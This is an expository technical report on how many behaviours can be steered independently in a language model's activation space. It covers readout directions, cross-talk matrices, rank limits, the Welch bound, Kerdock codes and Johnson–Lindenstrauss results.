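# How many behaviours can be steered independently in a d-dimensional activation space

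## Activations, steering vectors and what counts as independent control

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes the next a list of numbers for each piece of text. Steering adds a second list to this one, number by number. The later layers then compute from the altered list, and the model may, for example, refuse more often, flatter the user less or answer more tersely. The list has a fixed length, usually a few thousand numbers, but people might want to adjust many more behaviours than that. How many they can control independently through one such list depends on which of several reasonable definitions of "independently" they use.

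### The residual stream and the steering vector

The models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token, updating it layer by layer. This vector is the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the sum of the token's input embedding (the vector the model starts from) and the outputs of all the blocks up to a given layer. Because each block adds its output to this sum, a steering vector that a person adds reaches the later layers by the same route as the blocks' outputs.

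The number of entries in the vector is the dimension d. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, lists d = 4,096 for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and d = 3,584 for Qwen2.5 7B. Activation space is the space of all vectors of d real numbers that the state at one layer can take. If h is the state and a is a steering vector, steering replaces h by

h′ = h + αa,

where the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

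People usually get a from contrasting prompts. The simplest recipe, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes under the name Activation Addition, takes two prompts that differ in the wanted respect, runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer and subtracts. Contrastive Activation Addition does the same with many pairs and averages. Raj, for instance, used between 204 and 900 pairs for each of seven behaviours, each pair consisting of one prompt with two opposed answers. Because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, this gives

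a = μ₊ − μ₋,

the mean activation over examples that show the behaviour minus the mean over examples that do not.

*Steering large language models* (Wendler, 2024) gives a short argument for why subtracting mean activations isolates the intended feature. Suppose every activation recorded while the model writes Russian is the sum of a fixed "Russian" vector and a remainder that varies from text to text, and likewise for Chinese. The mean activation for each language is then its fixed vector plus the average remainder. If the average remainders are equal, subtracting the Russian mean from the Chinese mean leaves the Chinese vector minus the Russian one, which is what one would add to switch the output from Russian to Chinese. If the positive examples are also longer or more formal than the negative ones, the remainders don't fully cancel, and the difference in length or formality stays in the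 vector.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Wendler assumes that the activation is a sum of vectors, one for each thing the model represents. This is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features as directions in activation space, where a feature is any property of the text, such as its language or sentiment. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature the network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, and numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak form is still tenable mostly because it requires only that some features be directions. Evidence that sentiment is a direction in one model is not evidence about other features or later models.

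Lee and colleagues use a distinction from Park, Choe and Veitch that is useful for steering. It separates the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues show that the two are connected under a suitable inner product, but their proof covers only the last layer, and people steer in the middle layers. Raj's best layers for steering the three models with d = 4,096 were layers 11 to 16 of 32.

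If features are directions, a model can have more than d of them. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions, so that the cosine between any two is at most a small tolerance ε in absolute value. The cosine is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Sparse autoencoders rely on this idea to express each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 entries, or 8 and 32 times d. These figures are not a count of the model's features, because whoever trains the dictionary chooses its size.

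### Readout directions

Steering does not need the hypothesis in full. It needs the later layers to respond to a small push in a roughly linear way, and Duan writes down why they should. Let φ_i(h) be the strength with which behaviour i comes out when the state at the steered layer is h. For a small push the change is, to first order,

φ_i(h + αa) − φ_i(h) ≈ α b_i·a,

where b_i is the gradient of φ_i at h and the dot is the inner product. This b_i is the readout direction of behaviour i, the direction along which the later layers respond. A push perpendicular to b_i leaves the behaviour alone.

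The linear picture makes two approximations. It treats b_i as one fixed vector, although the gradient changes with h and so b_i differs somewhat from prompt to prompt. It also assumes a straight-line response, which fails when the push is large. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) points out that successful steering on familiar prompts is evidence only of local linearity, which almost any well-behaved function has over a small enough range. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified transformer that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α grows, and they find the same pattern in real models. However, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found only minor departures from a straight line when the push was weak enough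 to leave the text intact. The linear picture is therefore good enough for counting behaviours, as long as the count doesn't depend on very large pushes.

The person steering chooses the steering vector a_j, while the model's later layers determine the readout direction b_i. The two are easy to confuse because people usually approximate b_i with a linear probe (a direction fitted so that its inner product with h detects the behaviour), and often steer with the probe itself. Sadeghi and Becker tested this practice by comparing a continuous family of directions, ranging from a discriminant that discounts noisy directions to the plain difference of means, at an equal disturbance to unrelated text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models they tested, the best detector was not the best steering vector, and directions nearer the difference of means steered better.

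A probe's weight vector can point in a very different direction from the difference of means. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the weight vectors of 150 probes had a median cosine of only 0.30 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.23 (Qwen2.5 7B) with a pattern vector that was almost identical to the difference of means. This happens because a probe may weight some dimensions only to cancel noise they share with informative ones.

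A probe at the steered layer is an imperfect estimate of b_i because it picks up whatever correlates with the behaviour, whether or not the later layers use it. Ong and colleagues get a closer estimate by fitting a probe r_i a few layers later, along with a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the steered one. The predicted effect of a_j on behaviour i is then r_i·(Wa_j), which equals (Wᵀr_i)·a_j, so Wᵀr_i is an estimate of b_i.

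### Steering vectors may overlap

A common assumption, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) spells out, is that steering is free of interference when the concept directions are orthogonal to one another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that this asks for the wrong thing. Their subject is storage, with a_j as the vector that represents feature j and b_i as the probe that recovers feature i, but the algebra carries over to steering unchanged. They illustrate it with two features, "cat" and "happy". With coordinates picked here for easy arithmetic, let

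a_cat = (1, 0), a_happy = (1, 1), b_cat = (1, −1), b_happy = (0, 1).

The two steering vectors do not interfere, although they are only 45 degrees apart (cosine 0.71) and the common assumption predicts that they would interfere badly. The product b_cat·a_happy is 1 − 1 = 0, and b_happy·a_cat is also 0, while b_cat·a_cat and b_happy·a_happy are both 1. Adding 3a_cat + 2a_happy = (5, 2) therefore moves "cat" by 5 − 2 = 3 and "happy" by 2, as intended. For independent control, each steering vector has to be orthogonal to the readouts of the other behaviours.

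Steering with the readout direction would do worse. Adding b_cat = (1, −1) raises "cat" by 2 and lowers "happy" by 1.

Raising one readout without changing others can require a longer push. The shortest push that raises "cat" by 1 is (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.71 but also changes "happy". The push (1, 0) leaves "happy" unchanged but has length 1. Garg and colleagues construct cases where the representation vectors of all features point in almost the same direction and recovery still works. They also show that bounding the vectors' lengths rules this out. If every a_i and b_i has length 1, then as the permitted error goes to zero, a_i and b_i coincide and different features become orthogonal. Length is limited in steering too, because long pushes leave the region where the first-order approximation holds.

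### The cross-talk matrix

With n behaviours there are n readout directions and n steering vectors, and their inner products fill an n-by-n table. Call it C, with entries

C_ij = b_i·a_j.

Column j of C lists the effect of steering vector a_j on each behaviour. The diagonal entry C_jj is the intended effect, which we can scale to 1, and the other entries are cross-talk, the unwanted effects on other behaviours. Adding all the vectors at once with strengths z_1, …, z_n changes the readout of behaviour i by C_i1 z_1 + … + C_in z_n.

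The matrix need not be symmetric, since b_i·a_j and b_j·a_i involve four different vectors. Ong and colleagues measured such a table for 67 behaviours, with the steered behaviour in the rows (the transpose of C). They found pairs where the effect of steering the first behaviour on the second had the opposite sign to the effect of steering the second on the first. The cosine between the two steering vectors could not predict this, because it is the same in both directions.

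The smallest crowded case has d = 2 and three behaviours. Let the three readout directions be unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, and steer each behaviour along its own readout. The cross-talk matrix is then:

| | add a_1 | add a_2 | add a_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in behaviour 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| change in behaviour 2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| change in behaviour 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Raising behaviour 1 by one unit lowers each of the others by half a unit. A different a_1 can change how much each of them moves, but it cannot raise behaviour 1 and leave both others unchanged. To leave both unchanged, a_1 would have to be perpendicular to b_2 and b_3, and in a plane the only vector perpendicular to two different lines is zero. Putting b_2 and b_3 on the same line does not help, because then any vector that moves behaviour 2 also moves behaviour 3.

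If the diagonal entries are 1, no choice of readouts and steering vectors can keep every cross-talk entry below 1/2 in size. If one did, each diagonal entry would exceed the combined sizes of the other two entries in its row, and a matrix with that property is always invertible. But C can't be invertible, because it is the product of a 3-by-2 matrix and a 2-by-3 matrix.

### Four meanings of "independently steerable"

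Whether cross-talk of one half counts as failure depends on what the person steering wants to achieve. A realistic case is d = 4,096, as in the Llama and Mistral models above, with n = 1,000,000 candidate behaviours, or about 244 per dimension. The roughly 8.2 billion numbers in the readout directions and steering vectors then determine all trillion entries of the cross-talk matrix. Asking whether one can steer the million behaviours independently could mean any of four things.

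1. Can one set every combination of strengths exactly? For any list of a million target changes t_1, …, t_n, is there a single vector s of 4,096 numbers with b_i·s = t_i for every i?
2. Can one steer any single behaviour within a tolerance? For each j, is there a vector a_j with b_j·a_j = 1 whose cross-talk on each of the other 999,999 behaviours is at most ε in size?
3. Can one steer any k behaviours together within a tolerance? Whichever k behaviours a person picks, and whatever strengths between −1 and 1 they give them, does the sum of the k scaled steering vectors bring every readout, active or not, to within ε of its target?
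4. Can one produce every wanted on/off combination? Here a behaviour counts as present when its readout passes a threshold. For each wanted list of ons and offs, is there one vector that puts every readout on its proper side?

The first question concerns graded behaviours, whose strength a person wants to set to any chosen value. It is the most demanding of the four, since a yes to it implies a yes to the others. The second question is the k = 1 case of the third, but a yes for single behaviours does not guarantee a yes for larger k, because many small cross-talk terms can add up on the same readout. Garg and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the dimension needed for their storage version of the third question. The fourth question concerns only whether each behaviour is on or off, so a readout can take any value on the right side of its threshold. Its answer depends on which combinations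 are "wanted". A million on/off behaviours have 2^1,000,000 combinations, and someone who needs only those with a handful of behaviours switched on needs a minute fraction of them.

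## Why d numbers can set at most d graded behaviours exactly

No vector of 4,096 numbers can set a million graded behaviours to arbitrary strengths exactly. To first order, this follows from counting dimensions. Put the n readout directions side by side as the columns of a d-by-n matrix B. Adding a vector s to the activations then changes the behaviours by

t = Bᵀs,

where entry i of t is b_i·s. As s ranges over activation space, t ranges over a subspace whose dimension is the rank of B. The rank is the largest number of readout directions one can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others, and a d-dimensional space has room for at most d of those. Every list of n strengths is reachable only if the subspace is the whole n-dimensional space. That requires rank n, and hence n ≤ d.

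Steering can reach this limit. If no readout direction is a weighted sum of the others, s = B(BᵀB)⁻¹t produces the changes t exactly, and it is the shortest vector that does. The columns of B(BᵀB)⁻¹ are steering vectors without cross-talk. For the "cat" and "happy" readouts of the previous section, (1, −1) and (0, 1), these columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the steering vectors used there.

When n exceeds the rank, the reachable changes obey fixed equations. The three readout directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so t_1 + t_2 + t_3 = 0 whatever s is. Choosing two of the changes determines the third. With d = 4,096 and n = 1,000,000, the changes obey at least 995,904 independent equations of this kind.

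The nearest reachable list is also a poor approximation of the target list. If each of the million targets is +1 or −1 at random, the best s reproduces on average at most d/n, or 0.41%, of their total squared size, so the mean squared error per behaviour is about 0.996, compared with 1 without steering.

### Fixed vectors, layers and token positions

People usually steer by adjusting the strengths of a few fixed vectors. If r such vectors are the columns of a matrix A, the push is s = Az and its effect is BᵀAz. The person now has r signals, the strengths z_1 to z_r, and the rank of BᵀA is at most r. Raj's seven steering vectors can therefore set at most seven behaviours exactly, even though each vector has thousands of components. Preparing more than d vectors doesn't help, because the rank of BᵀA is also at most d.

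Steering in several places can raise the limit. With separate vectors s_1, …, s_L at L layers, the first-order effect is

t = B_1ᵀs_1 + … + B_Lᵀs_L,

where B_l holds the readout directions at layer l. The person now has Ld signals, or 131,072 for 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions. Separate vectors at different token positions add signals in the same way. A million exactly graded behaviours would take at least 245 such places. If the person reuses one vector s everywhere, the effect is (B_1 + … + B_L)ᵀs, which still depends on only d signals.

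Ld is only an upper limit, because a push in one place can duplicate a push in another. Suppose someone steers only the last token of a prompt and cares only about the next-token prediction. A push at layer 10 can affect that prediction only through the same token's state at layer 11. A freely chosen vector added at layer 11 can already produce any state there, so the push at layer 10 adds nothing. Pushes on an earlier token are less redundant, because attention passes that token's state to later tokens separately at each layer.

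### Nonlinear later layers

A similar limit holds for larger pushes if behaviour strengths satisfy a Lipschitz condition, even though the later layers of a model are not linear. Let Φ(s) be the list of n behaviour strengths after adding s, and suppose there is a constant M such that moving s by a distance δ moves Φ(s) by at most Mδ. Then the reachable lists occupy zero volume in n-dimensional space whenever n > d.

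A cube of side 1 in activation space divides into N^d small cubes of side 1/N. Each small cube has diagonal √d/N, so its image under Φ fits in a ball of radius M√d/N. The n-dimensional volume of that ball is a constant times 1/Nⁿ. All N^d balls together have a volume of at most a constant times N^(d−n), which goes to zero as N grows because n > d. Countably many cubes of side 1 fill activation space, and countably many sets of zero volume have zero volume together, so the image of the whole space has zero volume.

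A target list drawn at random from a box therefore has probability zero of being reachable, however small the box. The proof uses the Lipschitz condition only within one cube at a time, where every smooth map satisfies it. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) point out in *Activation Flow* that the logits (the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities) of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are real-analytic functions of the residual stream. They therefore have derivatives of every order. If randomly sampled text has a maximum length, its average rating is smooth too, because it is a finite sum of ratings times probabilities. If the model always picks the most probable token, the rating can jump, but it takes only finitely many values, so nobody can set it to an arbitrary real number.

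Even when n ≤ d, some targets may be unreachable. If the matrix of first derivatives has rank n at the current state, all targets close enough to the current strengths are reachable, but distant ones may not be. For example, a behaviour whose strength responds as tanh(s) never reaches 2. Tan and colleagues note that the final normalisation in their models keeps the logits within a bounded set.

The volume argument needs more than continuity. In 1890 the mathematician Giuseppe Peano constructed a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, so one number can set two others to any pair of values in the square. The curve is infinitely steep. If the square is divided into N² cells, each 1/N wide, the curve has to pass through all of them while its parameter runs from 0 to 1. It therefore moves a distance of about 1/N for each 1/N² of the parameter, which is a slope of about N,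 and this grows without limit as N increases. Steering this way would also require unlimited numerical precision.

A set with zero volume can still come close to every target, as a tightly wound spiral comes close to every point of a disc. However, this is impractical here because the readouts would have to change too steeply. Suppose we want to bring a million readouts to within 0.05 of any targets between 0 and 1, choosing s from a 4,096-dimensional cube of side 1. Counting small cubes as above shows that some readout would have to change by more than 10^200 per unit of push.

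### Sparse targets without tolerance

Someone who only ever wants one behaviour at a time asks for far fewer combinations. This doesn't relax the limit as long as the inactive behaviours must stay at exactly zero. Suppose that for each j there is a vector s_j that changes behaviour j by 1 and every other behaviour by 0. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix S, the requirement is

BᵀS = I,

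where I is the n-by-n identity matrix. The identity has rank n, and a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, so B has rank n and again n ≤ d. In the linear case, exact control of single behaviours already gives exact control of every combination, since one can add up the vectors s_j with any strengths.

In principle, a single number could select one of a million behaviours if the later layers are nonlinear enough, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite list of points. But the limit of d still holds for small graded changes. Suppose that changing behaviour j alone by a small amount t takes a push no longer than some fixed multiple of t. Dividing the push by t and letting t shrink then gives a vector whose first-order effect is on behaviour j alone. If this holds for every j, the rank argument applies as before.

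Steering more than d behaviours therefore requires tolerating some error, or using thresholds instead of exact strengths. The tolerance cannot be arbitrarily small. Suppose there are n behaviours, and each steering vector has an effect of 1 on its own behaviour. If every cross-talk entry is smaller than 1/(n − 1) in size, then n ≤ d, by the same argument that ruled out cross-talk below 1/2 for three behaviours in a plane. For a million behaviours, that bound is about one millionth. Tolerance is also of little use unless the targets are sparse, because the error of 0.996 above arises when all million behaviours have their own targets.

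### Weakly coupled combinations

Even with n ≤ d, some combinations of changes may take a push too long to be useful. The matrix Bᵀ is the Jacobian J of the behaviours, that is, the table of their first derivatives with respect to the activations. Its singular value decomposition is

J = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …,

where the v_a are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space, the u_a are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of behaviour changes, and the singular values σ_a are positive numbers in decreasing order. A push of length 1 along v_a changes the behaviours by σ_a in the combination u_a. Changing that combination by 1 therefore takes a push of length 1/σ_a. For a general reachable target t, the shortest push has squared length

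(u_1·t)²/σ_1² + (u_2·t)²/σ_2² + ….

Two behaviours, such as politeness and formality, might have unit readout directions only 5 degrees apart. The matrix with these directions as rows has rank 2, so in the linear model both behaviours can be set independently. But its singular values are 1.41 and 0.06, so raising both behaviours by 1 takes a push of length 1.0, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 takes a push of length 22.9. If the text becomes incoherent once the push is longer than 10, only the first change is usable.

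The number of usable combinations can be far below d. If R is the length of the longest workable push and τ is the smallest change worth making, the usable combinations are those with σ_a ≥ τ/R. R is finite in practice because the linear approximation fails for long pushes.

How quickly the singular values shrink is an empirical question. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured closely related quantities, with the next-token distribution as the output. They tracked changes in that distribution with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small push s, the divergence is about ½sᵀGs, where G is a d-by-d matrix that they compute from the later layers and the current prediction. The eigenvalues of G correspond to the squares σ_a².

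Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small (d = 768). Its eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so a push along the weakest of these directions has to be over a thousand times as long as one along the strongest to move the prediction equally far. The median effective rank, a count that gives weak directions little weight, was between 2% and 17% of d depending on the layer, or roughly 15 to 130 dimensions. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B it was below 0.2% of 4,096, or about eight dimensions, but this is weaker evidence because it was computed with an approximation that keeps only 50 directions. All these figures concern a single next-token prediction in a single context. A behaviour that shows over a whole paragraph depends on many predictions, and their strong directions may differ. The measurements are good evidence that coupling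 is very uneven, but they don't show how many behaviours can be steered.

Weak directions also have an advantage, because a push along them disturbs the prediction little. For a concept with readout direction q, the push that changes the concept by a given amount while moving the overall prediction least is proportional to G⁺q, where G⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of G (its inverse on the directions with nonzero eigenvalues). A push along q itself is shorter but can have larger side effects. Wang and colleagues steered three verb inflections, such as "run" to "runs", in GPT-2 Small. For the same change in the concept, pushing along q caused a median of 1.3 times as much divergence among unrelated tokens as pushing along G⁺q. Someone who wants to limit side effects may therefore accept a longer push, as long as it stays within R.

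Activations that vary in only a few directions do not imply a low-rank Jacobian, because a model can respond strongly to a push in a direction along which its activations rarely move. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that the Jacobian of the logits has rank at most d, even though a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. They cite effective ranks of about 60 for Llama 3.1 8B as evidence that the rank is far lower in practice. However, they computed these from how the activations vary across 200 prompts, and they acknowledge that they did not check the link to the Jacobian.

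### A test with 160 targets

Tan and colleagues tested the rank limit with both targets it allows and targets it forbids. They tried to recover correct answers from models that answered multiple-choice questions wrongly because of a prompt or fine-tuning. For k questions with q = 4 answer letters each, they looked for a single vector x that would bring all qk letter logits to chosen targets when added to every question's residual stream at one layer. The targets left the wrong letters' logits unchanged and put the correct letter's logit 5 above the highest of them. With 40 questions, there are 160 targets. In Qwen2.5 7B, where d = 3,584, this leaves 3,424 dimensions free, so many different vectors meet the same targets.

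They built x in 40 steps, recomputing the qk-by-d Jacobian at each step because the later layers are nonlinear. One version takes the shortest step that moves all the logits as required, dividing by every singular value, including the small ones. Another version uses only the five largest singular values and ignores the other combinations of logits, so it generally misses the targets.

Below the last layer, the Jacobian had full rank qk at the start of every run. At the layer that Tan and colleagues selected for each run, the exact version brought every logit to within 0.5 of its target in 179 of 180 runs with 4, 10 or 40 questions. At the last layer, it did not succeed for any question in runs of those sizes. The state at that layer passes only through a normalisation and the final readout, so the vector x can affect the logits only through four numbers that all questions share, one per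 letter, and one normalising factor per question. With 40 questions, x has only 44 numbers through which to set 160 targets, and the measured rank was exactly 44. With one question, the rank was 4, enough for its four logits, and the method succeeded for all 80 questions in the two Qwen models tested. All 3,584 dimensions were also available at the last layer, so the failure came from the limited rank.

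Meeting the targets exactly did not give the best steering on new questions. To measure accuracy, Tan and colleagues turned x into an edit that sets the state's coordinate along a single direction, and applied it at every token. When the edit was fitted to 40 questions, the six models with the exact version answered an average of 92% of the fitted questions correctly but only 61% of new ones. With the version that used five singular directions, they answered 84% and 85%. Without steering, they answered 5% of the new questions correctly. The five-direction version did better in 16 of 18 combinations of model and number of questions. Its advantage is less dependable than that count suggests, because among five fine-tuned Qwen models that differed only in the random seed, the exact version did better on three when fitted to 40 questions.

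Tan and colleagues suggest that the directions with small singular values are specific to the fitted questions. This is plausible, because the exact version pushes far along them to correct small details of those 40 questions. If so, the number of targets one can meet on chosen prompts may be much larger than the number of dimensions that are useful on new prompts. Five is not an estimate of the number of useful dimensions, because they fixed it before the runs without tuning it, and all 160 targets served one behaviour, answering correctly.

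## How the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows with dimension

Far more than d behaviours can each have their own steering vector if small side effects are acceptable. In the simplest case, each readout direction b_j has length 1 and is also the steering vector, so a_j = b_j. The cross-talk b_i·a_j is then the cosine between two readout directions, and the number of behaviours that fit is the largest number of unit vectors in d dimensions whose pairwise cosines are all at most ε in absolute value. That number is d when ε = 0 and grows exponentially with d for any fixed ε above zero, but at d = 4,096 it depends very strongly on ε.

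### Random directions

In a high-dimensional space, most pairs of directions are almost perpendicular. If we draw two unit vectors at random and rotate the space so that the first becomes (1, 0, …, 0), their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For d = 4,096, the typical size is 1/64, or 0.0156.

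Much larger cosines are rare. The probability that the cosine of two random vectors exceeds ε in size is at most

2exp(−dε²/2).

Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a cosine similarity above ε in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/2), which is about one in 400 million for ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096. A set of n random vectors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and adding this bound over all of them (a union bound) shows that the expected number of pairs above ε is less than n²exp(−dε²/2). If n is at most exp(dε²/4), the expected number is below 1, so at least one set of n vectors has no such pair, which means that at least about exp(dε²/4) nearly orthogonal directions exist.

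This argument throws away the whole draw because of a single bad pair. Choosing the directions one at a time does better. Each chosen direction rules out the part of the sphere that is too close to it or to its opposite, which is at most a fraction 2exp(−dε²/2) of the surface. Room for another direction remains as long as n times this fraction is below 1, so one can always reach at least ½exp(dε²/2) directions. The exponent is twice as large as before. For d = 4,096 the two guarantees are:

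| tolerance ε | one random draw | one direction at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 390 million |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^35 |

Both guarantees are useless at ε = 0.05 because an orthonormal basis already gives 4,096 directions with no overlap. The guarantees are lower bounds, so the true maximum can be far higher.

For a million behaviours, the tolerance must be 0.116 under the first argument and 0.084 under the second. If a million directions are instead drawn at random without any selection, the exact distribution of the cosine implies that a typical behaviour's largest cross-talk with any other is about 0.08, and that the largest among all pairs is about 0.11.

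These figures rise slowly with n, because they depend on n only through the square root of its logarithm. With ten trillion random directions, the largest cross-talk for a typical behaviour is about 0.12 in 4,096 dimensions and about 0.08 in 8,192. It is higher, at about 0.16, with only 100,000 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

### The least possible cross-talk

In 1974 Lloyd Welch published a lower limit on the largest cosine among n unit vectors. Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, proves an equivalent inequality in a few lines, using the eigenvalues of the table of cosines. With singular values instead of eigenvalues, the same argument covers any cross-talk matrix C whose diagonal entries are 1, even if the steering vectors differ from the readouts:

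1. C has rank at most d, so at most d of its singular values are nonzero.
2. The singular values of a matrix sum to at least the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is n.
3. If d numbers sum to at least n, their squares sum to at least n²/d.
4. The squares of the singular values have the same sum as the squares of all entries of C, which is at most n + n(n − 1)ε².

Hence n + n(n − 1)ε² ≥ n²/d, which rearranges to the Welch bound:

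ε ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

For three behaviours in a plane, the bound is 1/2, the value found earlier for directions 120 degrees apart. For a million behaviours in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.0156. Longer steering vectors don't lower it, because the proof uses only the entries of C.

The proof also shows that the root mean square of the cross-talk entries cannot be smaller than the Welch bound. Random directions have a root mean square of 1/√d, which for a million behaviours is only 0.2% above the minimum. Careful placement can therefore barely reduce this average, though it can greatly reduce the worst-case cross-talk.

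### What happens around 1/√d

Solving the Welch bound for n gives a ceiling on the number of behaviours when ε is below 1/√d:

n ≤ d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²).

Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, use this form and point out that n is below 2d whenever ε ≤ 1/√(2d). For d = 4,096, that means fewer than 8,192 behaviours at a tolerance of 0.011, and at most about 6,900 at 0.01. In this linear regime, accepting some cross-talk raises the limit only to a modest multiple of d. The limit rises steeply as ε approaches 1/√d, which is 0.0156 here, and reaches about 52,000 at ε = 0.015. At ε = 1/√d, the formula no longer gives a limit.

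The number of possible directions does jump there. One of the Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes from 1972, has codewords of 4,096 bits. Any two codewords that are not exact opposites differ in 2,016, 2,048 or 2,080 places. Writing each 0 as 1/64 and each 1 as −1/64 turns the codewords into unit vectors, with cosines of 1/64, 0 or −1/64. Keeping one vector from each opposite pair leaves 8,388,608 directions in 4,096 dimensions, with cosines of at most 1/64 (about 0.0156) in absolute value. The 4,096 coordinate axes can be added without exceeding that tolerance. This leaves ample room for a million behaviours, whose largest overlap would be almost exactly at the Welch bound and about a seventh of the largest overlap among a million random directions.

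For ε ≥ 1/√d, Alon bounds the number of behaviours from above by raising every entry of C to a power. At ε = 1/64, squaring the entries is enough. It leaves the diagonal at 1 and shrinks the cross-talk to at most 1/4,096, while the rank rises to at most d(d + 1)/2, or about 8.4 million. Applying the Welch argument to this new matrix shows that at most 16.8 million behaviours can have cross-talk within 1/64, which is about twice the number of Kerdock directions.

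Larger tolerances need higher powers. By choosing the power to suit ε, Alon proves that for ε between 1/√n and 1/2,

d ≥ c log n/(ε² log(1/ε)),

where c is a positive constant. Solved for n, this is

n ≤ exp(dε² log(1/ε)/c).

If ε is a fixed multiple of 1/√d, then dε² is constant and log(1/ε) grows like ½ log d, so the ceiling on the number of directions is a power of d. The Kerdock family, with d²/2 + d directions, belongs to this polynomial regime. If ε instead stays fixed while d grows, the ceiling is exponential in d. Its exponent exceeds the dε²/2 of the one-at-a-time construction only by a constant factor and a factor of log(1/ε), which is 2.3 at ε = 0.1. The number of directions therefore cannot grow much faster than exponentially in ε²d, however they are arranged.

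Alon does not give a value for c, so the theorem gives the form of the growth but not the largest number of directions at, say, ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096. Comparing areas gives an upper bound, but that bound can be far too high. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) divides the area of the sphere by the area of the non-overlapping region around each direction and gets a ceiling of about 10^711. The same calculation for exactly orthogonal directions gives 10^618, although the correct maximum is 4,096.

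### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Writers on superposition usually attribute the room for extra features to a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. They proved that a linear map can take any n points from a space of any dimension into one whose dimension is only a constant times log n/ε², while changing the distances between them by a factor of at most 1 + ε. Applying such a map to the origin and n perpendicular unit vectors in n-dimensional space gives n nearly orthogonal directions, because the map almost preserves the vectors' lengths and the distances between them, which determine the angles.

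The usual proof picks the map at random, so this is another form of the random draw, but with worse constants. Luisto worked through a common version, which requires d to exceed 8 ln n/ε². For cosines up to about 1/3 in 768 dimensions, it guarantees only 13 directions, while an orthonormal basis has 768. The bound is weak partly because a relative error in the distances can produce an error about twice as large in the cosines.

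The lemma also has to work for every set of points, including sets that are harder to compress than perpendicular vectors. Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, showed that no linear map can do better by more than a constant factor on the hardest sets. They also note that the lemma is not optimal for perpendicular vectors and small ε. For example, the 8.4 million Kerdock directions need only 4,096 dimensions at ε = 1/64, while ln n/ε² is about 65,000 even without a constant in front.

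*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) closes part of this gap by proving that a dimension proportional to log(2 + ε²n)/ε² always suffices. Earlier lower bounds imply that some sets of points need that much, unless n − 1 or the original dimension is smaller. The proof repeatedly halves the dimension instead of using one random projection. At each halving, a random walk gradually builds the new map, and once the error in some distance reaches a preset level, the walk takes only steps that don't change that distance.

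For n points in d dimensions, the resulting error is at most a constant times √(log(2 + n/d)/d), whereas a random projection gives √((log n)/d). The logarithm now depends on n/d instead of n. For a million points in 4,096 dimensions, it falls from 13.8 to 5.5. Jain does not specify the constant, so the theorem does not give a numerical error bound for this case.

### An estimate for real models

These results give the number of directions for a chosen ε. Applying them to a trained model requires choosing an ε that the model works with. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated it from the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. For each of several dozen models, Guha computed the cosine between every pair of embeddings and set ε = μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those cosines. The reasoning is that most pairs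 of tokens are unrelated, so their cosines show how much accidental similarity the model works with. Related pairs such as "cat" and "Cat" have higher cosines, which the cut-off is meant to exclude.

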